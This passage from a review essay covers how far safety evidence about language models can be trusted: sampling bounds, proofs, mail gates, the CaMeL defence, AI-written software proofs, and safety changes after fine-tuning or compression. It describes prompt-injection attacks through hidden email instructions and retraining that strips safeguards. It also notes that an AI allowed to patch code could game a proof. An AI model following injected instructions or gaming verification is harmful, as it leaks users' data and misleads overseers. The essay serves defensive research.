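Testers can infer little about one prompt from a bound on another, so they also need a way to describe a whole set. Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random, run BEAVER on each, and put a Clopper-Pearson interval around the share that is risky. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the email prompts and 27 percent of the code prompts in their set are risky for each of the five models. For toxic text, this lower bound ranges from 14 percent for Qwen3-4B to 90 percent for Gemma-3-12B.

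These claims combine a verdict on each prompt, which is certain, with a statistical inference about the set. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the claims can understate the danger, and a low figure wouldn't show that a model is safe.

The result also depends on who chose the prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for specifying how prompts are chosen. A Lumos program describes the prompts as a graph. For a conversation, each node might be a question linked to related questions, and a random path through the graph gives a series of questions to ask in order. The program samples paths independently, collects the model's responses and calculates a confidence interval. It needs only the model's outputs, so a customer who rents a model can also use it.

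With this method, Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, which reads both images and text, had at most a 10 percent chance of giving a safe response when driving scenes involved a right turn in the rain. They also ran BEAVER inside a Lumos program and found, with 95 percent confidence, that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had at least a 24 percent chance of revealing private email information. On Wadhwa and colleagues' prompts, the average for a Qwen3 model of that size was about 48 percent. Both sets of prompts were designed to cause leaks, so neither figure is a general leak rate.

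Lumos may improve usability more than it strengthens the guarantee. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that policymakers can't audit the safety requirement in ordinary test scripts because it is hidden among technical details. A short program that defines the set of prompts gives people something specific to disagree about. The researchers also report that leading language models can write correct Lumos programs without examples. This would save labour, but someone still has to check that the program describes the right prompts.

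### Bounds on filtered answers

Developers can also filter a model's answers and bound the risk that remains. In *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), a second network, called a guardrail model, scores each claim (roughly a sentence) for safety as the first model writes it. If the score is too poor, the system deletes the claim and the first model tries again.

One way to bound the remaining risk is to run the filtered system on a set of calibration prompts, average the risk scores, and calculate an upper limit on the average for future prompts of the same kind. If the average over 500 prompts were 2 percent, for example, the limit at 95 percent confidence would be just under 4 percent. In tests of this method, every certified setting kept the measured risk below the target of 10 percent. Filtering took about 7 seconds per answer, compared with more than 40 seconds for generating ten answers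 and picking the safest.

The weak point is that Kang and colleagues define risk as 1 minus the probability that the guardrail assigns to "safe", so the same guardrail filters and grades the answers. A harmful answer that it misclassifies as safe passes the filter and also lowers the measured risk. The certificate therefore limits the guardrail's average risk score, and limits actual harm only as far as the guardrail can detect it. A separate grader would make the evidence more convincing.

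### Proofs based on how a model works

While BEAVER covers the likely answers to one prompt, a compact proof uses an explanation of how the model works to try to cover every prompt in a defined set without running the model on each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers on a very simple task, which was to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

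One could prove how accurate such a model is by testing all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. The researchers looked for a faster method based on the model's internal workings. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to control how much each token influences the output. In these models, raising a number by one multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4, and the model then copied the number that received the most attention.

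This explanation shortens the proof. For example, checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough, because an argument about attention extends the result to all other inputs. The models' true accuracy averaged 99.92 percent.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
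| Use more of the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 points. The third lowers it by another 25 points and saves much less additional work. Because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, the proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. In one of the short proofs, a cruder treatment of these irregularities reduced the guaranteed accuracy from 63 percent to 0.0003 percent, although the models were just as accurate as before.

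Later work has extended the method but hasn't solved this problem. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains and formally analyses layers of ordinary neurons, which Gross and colleagues had left out of their models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) deals with the labour of writing each proof by hand. It derives proofs from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the first one's internal signals as a combination of simpler features. The error at each layer obeys

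error after layer l ≤ K × error after layer l − 1 + new error at layer l

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 at each of 12 layers, an error at the start could grow 4,096-fold. For a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gives useful limits for single layers of neurons but none for the whole model.

The explanations may also be unreliable. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used proof tools to check networks that researchers use as readable stand-ins for parts of a language model. They tested which features stayed among the strongest when they replaced words with synonyms. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they could prove this for only two or three of the top 20 features, even after retraining the stand-in to be more faithful. The instability comes partly from GPT-2 itself, which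 changed its predicted next word in 21 percent of cases when a single word was replaced. The proof tools could handle only one layer at a time. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses similar tools to identify the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, with guarantees that hold over a continuous range of inputs.

Another option is to calculate an estimate from the weights without proving a bound. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track the approximate distribution of signals through a network, layer by layer, without running any inputs. For the same amount of computation, their estimates in some cases had less than a hundredth of the squared error of sampling, and the advantage grew for rarer events, which are hard to measure by testing. But the networks were small and untrained, with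 random weights, and an estimate can be too high or too low.

None of this work is close to bounding how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Harm also lacks an exact definition, unlike "the largest of four numbers".

### What the oracle leaves out

All the bounds apply to answers that the oracle classifies as harmful. BEAVER's oracle for toxic text is a classifier called Detoxify, and text that scores at least 0.5 counts as toxic. In an earlier set of tests with 318 prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8, and the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201. The bounds were sound at both thresholds, but the mathematics can't determine which threshold matches what people find toxic.

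Simpler oracles have more obvious flaws. In several experiments, Nazeri and colleagues used lists of forbidden terms, which can also reject a refusal that mentions one of the terms. BEAVER's oracle for private data rejects any answer that contains an address from a list of 3,294. A model that correctly guesses a company address from a person's name and the pattern of colleagues' addresses would therefore count as leaking it, even if the model had never memorised it.

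Incomplete code can also pass the oracle's check. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Wadhwa and colleagues checked whether safe code in the reasoning led to safe code in the answer. For one model, the answer was risky in 49 percent of cases where the oracle had accepted the code in the reasoning. In the cases they inspected, the code in the reasoning ended before the dangerous line.

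A tester can raise the limit to allow for harm that the oracle misses, as in the office agent's record. But the tester has to estimate the miss rate from examples that people have judged, so the limit is again statistical rather than certain. The examples also have to resemble the answers to this prompt.

Wadhwa and colleagues point out that benchmarks and attack tests rely on the same oracles as BEAVER, so unreliable oracles undermine all of them. BEAVER is therefore no worse in this respect, but further search brings little benefit once the oracle's errors are larger than the gap between the bounds.

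### Long answers, access and agents

BEAVER's tests limited answers to 16 tokens for an email address and 32 tokens (about two dozen words) for code and toxic text. An answer that reached the limit counted as complete, so the results don't cover anything harmful that would have come later.

Longer answers are much harder to verify because the probability spreads over so many wordings. If a model gives its most likely next token a probability of 90 percent every time, the probability of even the most likely branch falls below 0.001 after 66 tokens. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would then stop before completing a single answer of that length. It could still show that a model is risky if the violations appear early, but it could hardly ever show that a model is safe.

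BEAVER could also fail to reach a verdict even when answers were short. One reasoning model decided to refuse a toxic request in 301 of its chains of reasoning. BEAVER certified the answer that followed as safe in one of these cases and as risky in nine. It could not decide the other 291, because there are many ways to word a refusal and each has a low probability.

Access to the model is another obstacle. BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, Nazeri and colleagues' search also needs its internal signals, and a compact proof needs the weights. Developers can run these checks on their own models, and anyone can run them on open-weight models. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish certified rates for others to recompute. The recomputed rates might differ slightly. When the researchers repeated the same check, three to six of 300 verdicts changed because the model returned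 slightly different probabilities.

Harm from agents is even harder to bound because they act over many steps. If the office agent has a 10 percent chance of leaking a file at each of 20 steps, its chance of at least one leak is 88 percent. To keep that chance below 0.1 percent, each step would need a limit of about 0.005 percent, which is 2,000 times stricter than the threshold in BEAVER's tests.

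A limit for the first step also doesn't apply to the second, because by then the agent has read an email or opened a file, which changes its prompt. At two minutes per check, 20 steps would take about 40 minutes and cover only one course of events. Covering the others would require a branch for every email that might arrive, and the company can't use the agent's token probabilities to estimate how likely each email is.

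## Proofs about the software and surroundings of a model

Nobody can yet bound what an office agent will try to do over 20 steps. But a company can prove properties of the ordinary program that carries out the language model's requests, without proving anything about the model itself. That program may have only a few hundred lines, and its authors chose every rule in it. Engineers have also been proving properties of such programs for decades longer than they have for network weights.

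### A gate for the office agent

A language model can't send an email by itself. It produces text in an agreed format, such as send(file, recipient), and conventional software reads the text and contacts the mail server. The company can put a gate at this point, a small program that applies three rules in order:

1. If the recipient is on the staff list, deliver the message.
2. If any attachment is on the list of labelled files, refuse.
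3. Otherwise, deliver the message.

The property is that no labelled file goes to an outsider as an attachment. The gate delivers messages only under rules 1 and 3. Under rule 1 the recipient is internal, and the gate reaches rule 3 only if no attachment is on the list, so the property holds. The proof does not depend on the model, so it covers every text the model could produce, including text that an attacker tricks it into producing. The proof also remains valid if the model is retrained or replaced with another supplier's, so re-verification after a model update takes almost no effort.

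The proof depends on the gate's surroundings. The gate has to be the agent's only way to send files out, so the agent can't have the mail password or a web browser that uploads files. The agent also can't have permission to edit either list. The gate has to recognise a labelled file, too. Comparing file names misses a renamed copy, and comparing digital fingerprints misses a zipped one.

Pasted text is harder, because no short program can recognise every paraphrase of a secret. A second kind of gate avoids the problem by tracking what the agent has read. Once the agent opens a labelled file, the gate marks the session as tainted and blocks all mail to outsiders until it has erased the agent's memory. To prove that no labelled content gets out, an engineer shows that one statement stays true after every possible action:

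while the session is untainted, nothing in the agent's memory came from a labelled file

This is true at the start, and opening a labelled file can't make it false, because that taints the session. But opening an unlabelled file can make it false, because the agent might copy the price list into a new file on Tuesday and open the copy in a fresh session on Wednesday. The proof fails until the company adds a rule that everything the agent writes in a tainted session, including internal mail, is also labelled. Much of the value of attempting a proof is in finding such gaps.

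With the extra rule, the gate stops quotations, paraphrases, translations and coded messages without needing an oracle to recognise them. But the agent can no longer read a labelled contract and then answer a supplier's question about it. If 15 of every 100 tasks need both steps, and the agent completes them all without the rule, the rule lowers the share of tasks it completes by 15 percentage points. Labels also spread, and after a year half the company's files might carry one.

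### CaMeL and the price of a guarantee

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies the same idea to individual pieces of data instead of whole sessions. It describes CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them.

The system uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. The second reads untrusted material such as emails and extracts the values that the program needs, but cannot use tools. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and it checks a security policy before each tool call.

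Suppose an employee asks the agent to find a supplier's address in the latest email and send her the delivery schedule. The email also contains a hidden instruction to send the price list to a stranger. That instruction can't add a step, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the email. It might still get the second model to return the stranger's address instead of the supplier's. But the interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted email, so the policy can block the message or ask the employee to confirm it. The design therefore guarantees that untrusted text can't change the sequence of actions, and that values taken from it reach a tool only when the policy allows.

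On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with this guarantee, while an undefended system completed 84 percent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. Many companies would probably accept both drawbacks for an agent that handles payments or contracts, but perhaps not for one that books meeting rooms.

The guarantee does not cover every attack. A malicious email can still make a summary false, because a misleading summary does not break any rule about tools. The company also has to write the policies, and if these require confirmation too often, employees will get used to clicking "yes". The guarantee follows from the system's design, so a programming error in the interpreter could still break it.

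Proving that the gate's own code is sound removes most of that last risk. *Keel* (2026) describes such a gate inside the Linux operating system, which lets users load small programs into its core. Keel checks a certificate that comes with each program, and its developers proved that the checker is sound. They then fuzzed it, along with an existing checker from a project called BCF, by feeding both mutated inputs. Across about 64 million certificates, Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while the tests exposed at least five bugs in BCF's checker.

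### The falling cost of proof

Proving that real software is correct used to take far more work than writing it. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) note in *Pre-QED* that it took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. The code had roughly 8,700 lines, and the proof, finished in 2009, had about 200,000 according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Verification therefore took about four hours of expert work per line of code. At this rate, a gate of 300 lines would take one expert about eight months.

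Experts wrote such proofs in a proof assistant like Rocq or Lean, a program that checks every step with a small core called the kernel. The kernel rejects invalid steps no matter who wrote them, so an unreliable author is acceptable as long as it eventually produces a valid proof. This makes language models well suited to the job. Theorem, a verification company, reports that AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean with about two person-days of human effort. The company estimates that doing this by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. However, translating a textbook is easier than proving something new about untidy code.

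In October 2026 the method reached software that people use every day. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a joint project with Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Each library already had a fuzz harness, a short test program that feeds it random data to see whether it crashes. Lim and colleagues explain how the project turned these tests into theorems. The researchers compiled library and harness into one program, and software then generated the statement that Claude had to prove:

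for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory-safety violation and no failed assertion

The statement covers every memory layout and operating system response that the machine model includes. That model describes a RISC-V processor, an open design, running a single-threaded Linux program with all its libraries built in. When Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the patched version, so some theorems are about the repaired code instead of the code that people had installed. An AI that is allowed to patch code could cheat by rewriting a program until it can't crash, so the researchers penalised patches and logged them for auditing.

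The project covered 239 entry points, with about 600,000 lines of Rocq in a typical proof. The total in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) is 900 times the length of seL4's proof. But a proof that a program never crashes is much weaker than seL4's proof that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires, so comparing lengths overstates what the newer work achieved. Still, the project found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing rarely reaches. The work of writing proofs has also moved from people to computers, and Lim and colleagues list the token cost of generating proofs as one of the things that must improve before verification becomes routine.

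The machine model is a more serious limitation. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different standard C library. Leip's company, Zellic, has since published a proof about a complete x86 program. A routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V set-up and 316 in the x86 version. The x86 proof also assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash during startup.

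*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's verification of parts of Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages. The proofs are about the protocol's reference implementation on ARM processors. The properties include authentication and forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which people have to trust because no proof covers them.

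The project to verify Signal with AI took four weeks, according to a press report that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. Human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents marked 1 percent of the codebase for a second look. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. They also tested the system on older versions with known flaws, and it identified the flaws and showed that no proof was possible. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proofs cover one-to-one sessions and messaging, not the whole library.

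Four weeks and 20 person-years aren't directly comparable, since several people worked on Signal and the two proofs concern different properties. Expert guidance is also still necessary. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system for teaching, but researchers designed the layers of the proof and gave the agents instructions about three times as long as the paper. Even so, a proof about a 300-line gate would now take a company days or weeks of expert time, much of it spent deciding what to prove.

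### Bugs outside the proof

Proved software can still fail because of a flaw in something that was not proved, such as the proof checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a flaw that let the proof checker Lean accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem within about three hours and fixed the rest within five days. Running a proof through several independently written checkers helps, because a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in all of them.

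More often, the bug is in the software around the proved part. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a proved compression program exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program needs to run. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reviews a decade of work on cryptographic libraries and reports that bugs kept appearing in unverified wrappers and interfaces, but not in the verified components. Cryspen's founders built some of those libraries, so they aren't neutral, but the pattern is what one would expect. For the office agent, the most likely weak point is the code that reads the model's text and passes a file name to the gate.

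### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, extends this approach from email to AI systems that act in the physical world. It combines a world model and a specification with a verifier, which must prove that the system meets the specification within that model. A "gatekeeper" then runs only plans or controllers that have a valid proof.

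The best argument for the proposal is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A system far cleverer than its overseers could hide a flaw in a plan from every reviewer and test, but it can't get a false proof past a correct checker. People could therefore use an AI they neither trust nor understand by asking it for a plan with a proof and discarding everything that fails the check. The results of October and November 2026 support half of this argument, since AI wrote millions of lines of proof that nobody had to read.

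In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that proofs about powerful AI would soon be technically feasible and were the only path to guaranteed control. The second claim is close to true by definition, because hardly anything weaker than a proof counts as a guarantee. It remains doubtful how much of the real world a proof can cover.

No proof covers errors in its own world model. The xv6 researchers found a bug in their model of the RISC-V processor, even though people design processors and write manuals for them. Models also leave things out. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program changes data in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. A proof that assumes stored data changes only when a program writes to it could be valid and still give no protection against Rowhammer. If processors are this hard to model, a model of how a new drug or a persuasive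 message affects people will be far less accurate.

Defenders reply that a useful guarantee doesn't need a model of everything. A controller for a power grid acts through a limited number of switches, and engineers have well-tested equations for what the switches do. Monitoring software can compare the grid's behaviour with the model and hand control to a simple backup controller when they diverge. This reply is convincing where the system has few ways to act and errors show up before they do harm. The mail gate meets both conditions fairly well, but a general chatbot meets neither because it acts through what people do with its answers. Guarantees for bounded domains may be enough to make many AI products safer, but they don't guarantee the safety of general-purpose AI.

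### ARIA's change of direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tested this proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme, with £59 million in funding and Dalrymple as director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

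In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the selection of a team that would have trained specialised AI to use the programme's tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded expectations, so frontier models would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency moved £18 million from this work to the tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity because, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

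The new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), completes the change. In it, Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. Secure software comes first, partly because of a precedent in an American military research programme, where verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

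Dalrymple's technical forecast looks accurate a year later, since general-purpose models did learn to write large proofs. The political half of the plan fared worse. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 for a first demonstration was a verified firewall, which can protect a water plant from an AI-assisted attack but doesn't restrict what the attacking model can do. ARIA now mostly proves properties of software that AI might attack or write, which is useful but retreats from the original aim of containing powerful AI.

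### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will then have to audit carefully. Lim and colleagues make the stronger claim that the main difficulty has shifted from finding proofs to deciding what to prove. Their main example is the Anthropic and Theorem project, which took whatever the existing test program did as its specification.

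They illustrate the problem with an invented library for reading data in chunks. The test program opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it, and is proved never to crash. The proof is correct, but the library is unsafe because it limits each read to the total length of the stream instead of the length that remains. If an ordinary user reads 40 bytes twice from a stream of 64, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end, which can expose private data.

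To see how much real proofs leave out, Lim and colleagues counted the functions each test program uses in 29 of the libraries. They then had AI agents write broader harnesses that allow any legal sequence of calls.

| Library | Use | Functions in the original harness | Functions in the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | Compression | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 | Compression | 33.3% | 100.0% |
| libpcap | Capturing network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
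| cJSON | Reading structured data | 6.5% | 100.0% |
| Varnish | Speeding up websites | 0.7% | 71.7% |
| Average of all 29 | | 22.1% | 89.3% |

A "verified" label on Varnish would therefore mislead most people who saw it. The percentages still overstate what the original proofs cover, because they include every function that appears in the harness, even if the harness calls it in only one way.

AI-written specifications can have correct syntax but the wrong meaning. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a benchmark on which leading models' descriptions of real systems scored close to 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for matching the actual code. In another study it cites, Lean accepted 89.5 percent of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5 percent kept the original meaning. If both figures refer to the same statements,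 about a third of the translations that Lean accepted were wrong. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the measurements come from other researchers, and Dantas and colleagues also found poor translations of plain-language requirements.

One of their examples shows how such an error can escape notice. Researchers gave an AI translator the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The translator added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement became true only because it applied to no cases, and Lean would accept a proof of it. A reviewer who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would conclude that 51 was right.

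The office agent's rule has a similar weakness. A gate that refuses every message satisfies it, so the company also has to specify which messages the gate must deliver. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to name the verified property instead of calling software "formally verified". For the gate, that would mean naming both properties and stating that the first depends on the staff list.

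Some evidence suggests that specification is not the only bottleneck. Lim and colleagues' agents wrote the 29 new harnesses automatically, and the researchers only inspected them lightly and rewrote none. Proving these harnesses may be harder than writing them. The old harnesses follow one fixed sequence of calls, whereas the new ones allow sequences of any length, so a proof has to describe every state the library could reach. The researchers released the new harnesses as open challenges for other people's provers. Proof now takes little effort for shallow properties, and for some deep ones where experts did careful preparatory work, as with Signal, but it isn't yet clear that the same is true for whole libraries.

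Human review seems to be the firmer limit. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that encrypt a large share of internet traffic, because each has more than 2,000 functions and nobody could properly review a harness of that size. The Signal proofs have the same problem because they depend on 26,000 trusted lines. At 100 lines an hour, one careful reader would need 260 hours, or more than six working weeks, to review them. A mail gate is easier to review because its specification can fit on a page that the manager, the lawyer and the engineer can all read.

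## Whether evidence still holds after a model is changed or deployed

The proof about the mail gate still holds when the model is replaced because it does not rely on any facts about the model. Nearly everything else the company knows about its office agent, including the leak rate from 3,000 requests, describes one set of weights in one set-up. Companies often change the weights or the set-up by fine-tuning a model on their own documents, compressing it to run on cheaper machines or connecting it to another tool. Experiments on changed models suggest that safety results seldom carry over automatically. It is hard to predict even whether a change will make a model safer or more dangerous.

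### Safeguards under deliberate retraining

Developers who publish a model's weights face the hardest case, because anyone can retrain the model. Many have relied on safeguards added after the main training, such as unlearning, which suppresses a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites multiple studies in which retraining undid such safeguards within several hundred steps (individual adjustments of the weights) or fewer.

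Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on data filtered to remove dangerous text. They flagged a document if it contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the total in the main stage of training. A milder version kept flagged documents in the final stage of training if a small classifier classified them as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

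The researchers tested the models' dangerous knowledge with a proxy set of multiple-choice questions. They dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, which was sensible because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the full set. They then retrained the models on biology papers. The models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards. The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so it is practical for developers to run this kind of test before a release.

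How the models respond to harmless retraining matters more to most companies. After further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered models still did no better on the dangerous questions. Circuit breaking, a leading safeguard that scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working under the same training, so a customer could remove it by accident.

Filtering information out of a model's training data does not stop the model from using that information when it is supplied later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking helped here, but no defence the team tested withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. Filtering may therefore offer little protection when a model is deployed as an agent that can search the web.

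The "ten times" figure can also overstate resistance, because a better attack may exist. If the best known attack needs 10,000 steps, the best possible attack needs at most 10,000, and perhaps far fewer. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same models' weights in an equivalent form that left their behaviour unchanged, and found that the filtered model's advantage could then vanish or reverse. They suggest that filtering may give little or no resistance once such rewrites are considered. Three runs of 293 updates per setting are limited evidence for that conclusion, but they do show that a resistance figure is not a guarantee.

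Active suppression during training may add to the effect of filtering the training text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and added occasional training steps that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text.

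| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the retraining needed by 20, and unlearning by about 1.5. The growth with model size is encouraging, but 2.09 million tokens of retraining is only about a hundredth of a percent of the model's training text, which would be very little work for an attacker. Suppression also made the model slightly worse at biology, an ability many users would want to keep.

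### Ordinary fine-tuning

Most companies fine-tune a model for ordinary reasons, such as teaching it their house style. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model lost some of their safety training after fine-tuning on two popular sets of harmless instructions. The loss varied by type of harm, so a spot check on one type could miss it.

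In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on harmless data and saved 150 versions along the way. They tested the models with 440 unsafe requests, and fine-tuning raised the share fulfilled in every case. The size of the increase was surprisingly unstable. With the same data and settings, one model fulfilled 73 or 82 percent of the requests depending on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Safety evidence therefore applies only to the specific weights tested, and a model retrained with the same data and settings needs its own test.

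A model fine-tuned on its own answers was much less harmful than the same model fine-tuned on human-written answers to the same questions. The new content seems to cause most of the harm, more than the retraining process itself.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, got less discouraging results when they fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the last pass, which gave the best accuracy on the new task, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, and one smaller model was safer. Only Llama-3.2-1B ended up more harmful on average, and it had also got worse in the study by Fraser and colleagues.

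Part of the disagreement comes from the language models used as oracles to judge the answers. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, some models answered everything with a single letter, such as "B", even when asked for dangerous advice. These answers were harmless, but the oracle marked many of them unsafe. An oracle that worked on the original model can therefore fail on the changed one, so the company has to recheck the oracle as well as the model.

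The largest comparison, *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that models often improved on one safety test while getting worse on another. Smaller studies of medical models fit this pattern. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that medical training made one family of models safer and three others less safe. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), two medical models scored 4.50 and 4.85 for safety, while the general models they came from scored 5.60 and 6.40.

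*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that fine-tuning open models on 5,000 real customer service exchanges about bookings cut the share of firm refusals from 42.6 percent to single digits. The drop was largest when the messages still contained personal data. This finding should probably worry the office agent's owner most, because fine-tuning an agent on a company's own mailboxes would be very similar.

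The language of the fine-tuning data also affects whether safety evidence still holds. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* examines models fine-tuned on harmless data in nine languages. In some settings, the models complied with harmful requests four times as often after fine-tuning, and general ability scores did not reveal this change. A firm that fine-tunes in German and runs its safety test in English may miss the problem.

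### Compression

Compression seems less risky than further training, since it doesn't teach the model anything. A common method, quantization, rounds each weight to one of a few values. Using 4 bits per weight allows 16 values and shrinks the file to about a quarter of its original size. Most models on phones and laptops are compressed this way, often by someone other than the developer.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit copies. On 400 prompts designed to get around safety training, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0 percent of the time and its copy 34.8 percent. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not better at recognising harm. In another test, where Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, the original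 Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 18.0 percent of the time and its copy 24.2 percent. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights produced changes that averaged close to zero, while applying half of the real error to the Llama model produced roughly half of the real effect. The particular pattern of errors therefore caused the effect. Another popular 4-bit format left both models' behaviour unchanged. Calling a copy "the 4-bit version" of a tested model is therefore too vague to show which evidence applies to it, and each copy needs to be compared with its original.

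Averages across models can hide large changes in individual models. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), a group of small models together refused 18.6 percent of harmless requests before compression and 19.1 percent at 4 bits, but one model's rate rose by 22.4 percentage points and another's fell by 15.2. Accuracy scores can also miss changes in refusal rates. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), the model whose accuracy held up best refused 37.3 percent of unethical medical requests before compression and 30.7 percent after.

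Rounding to 8 bits seems much safer. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies had a significantly different rate of harmful answers, although the verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of individual prompts, in both directions. Developers should therefore compare rates over many prompts before and after compression, because a few favourite examples will show alarming changes that don't reflect a change in the overall rate.

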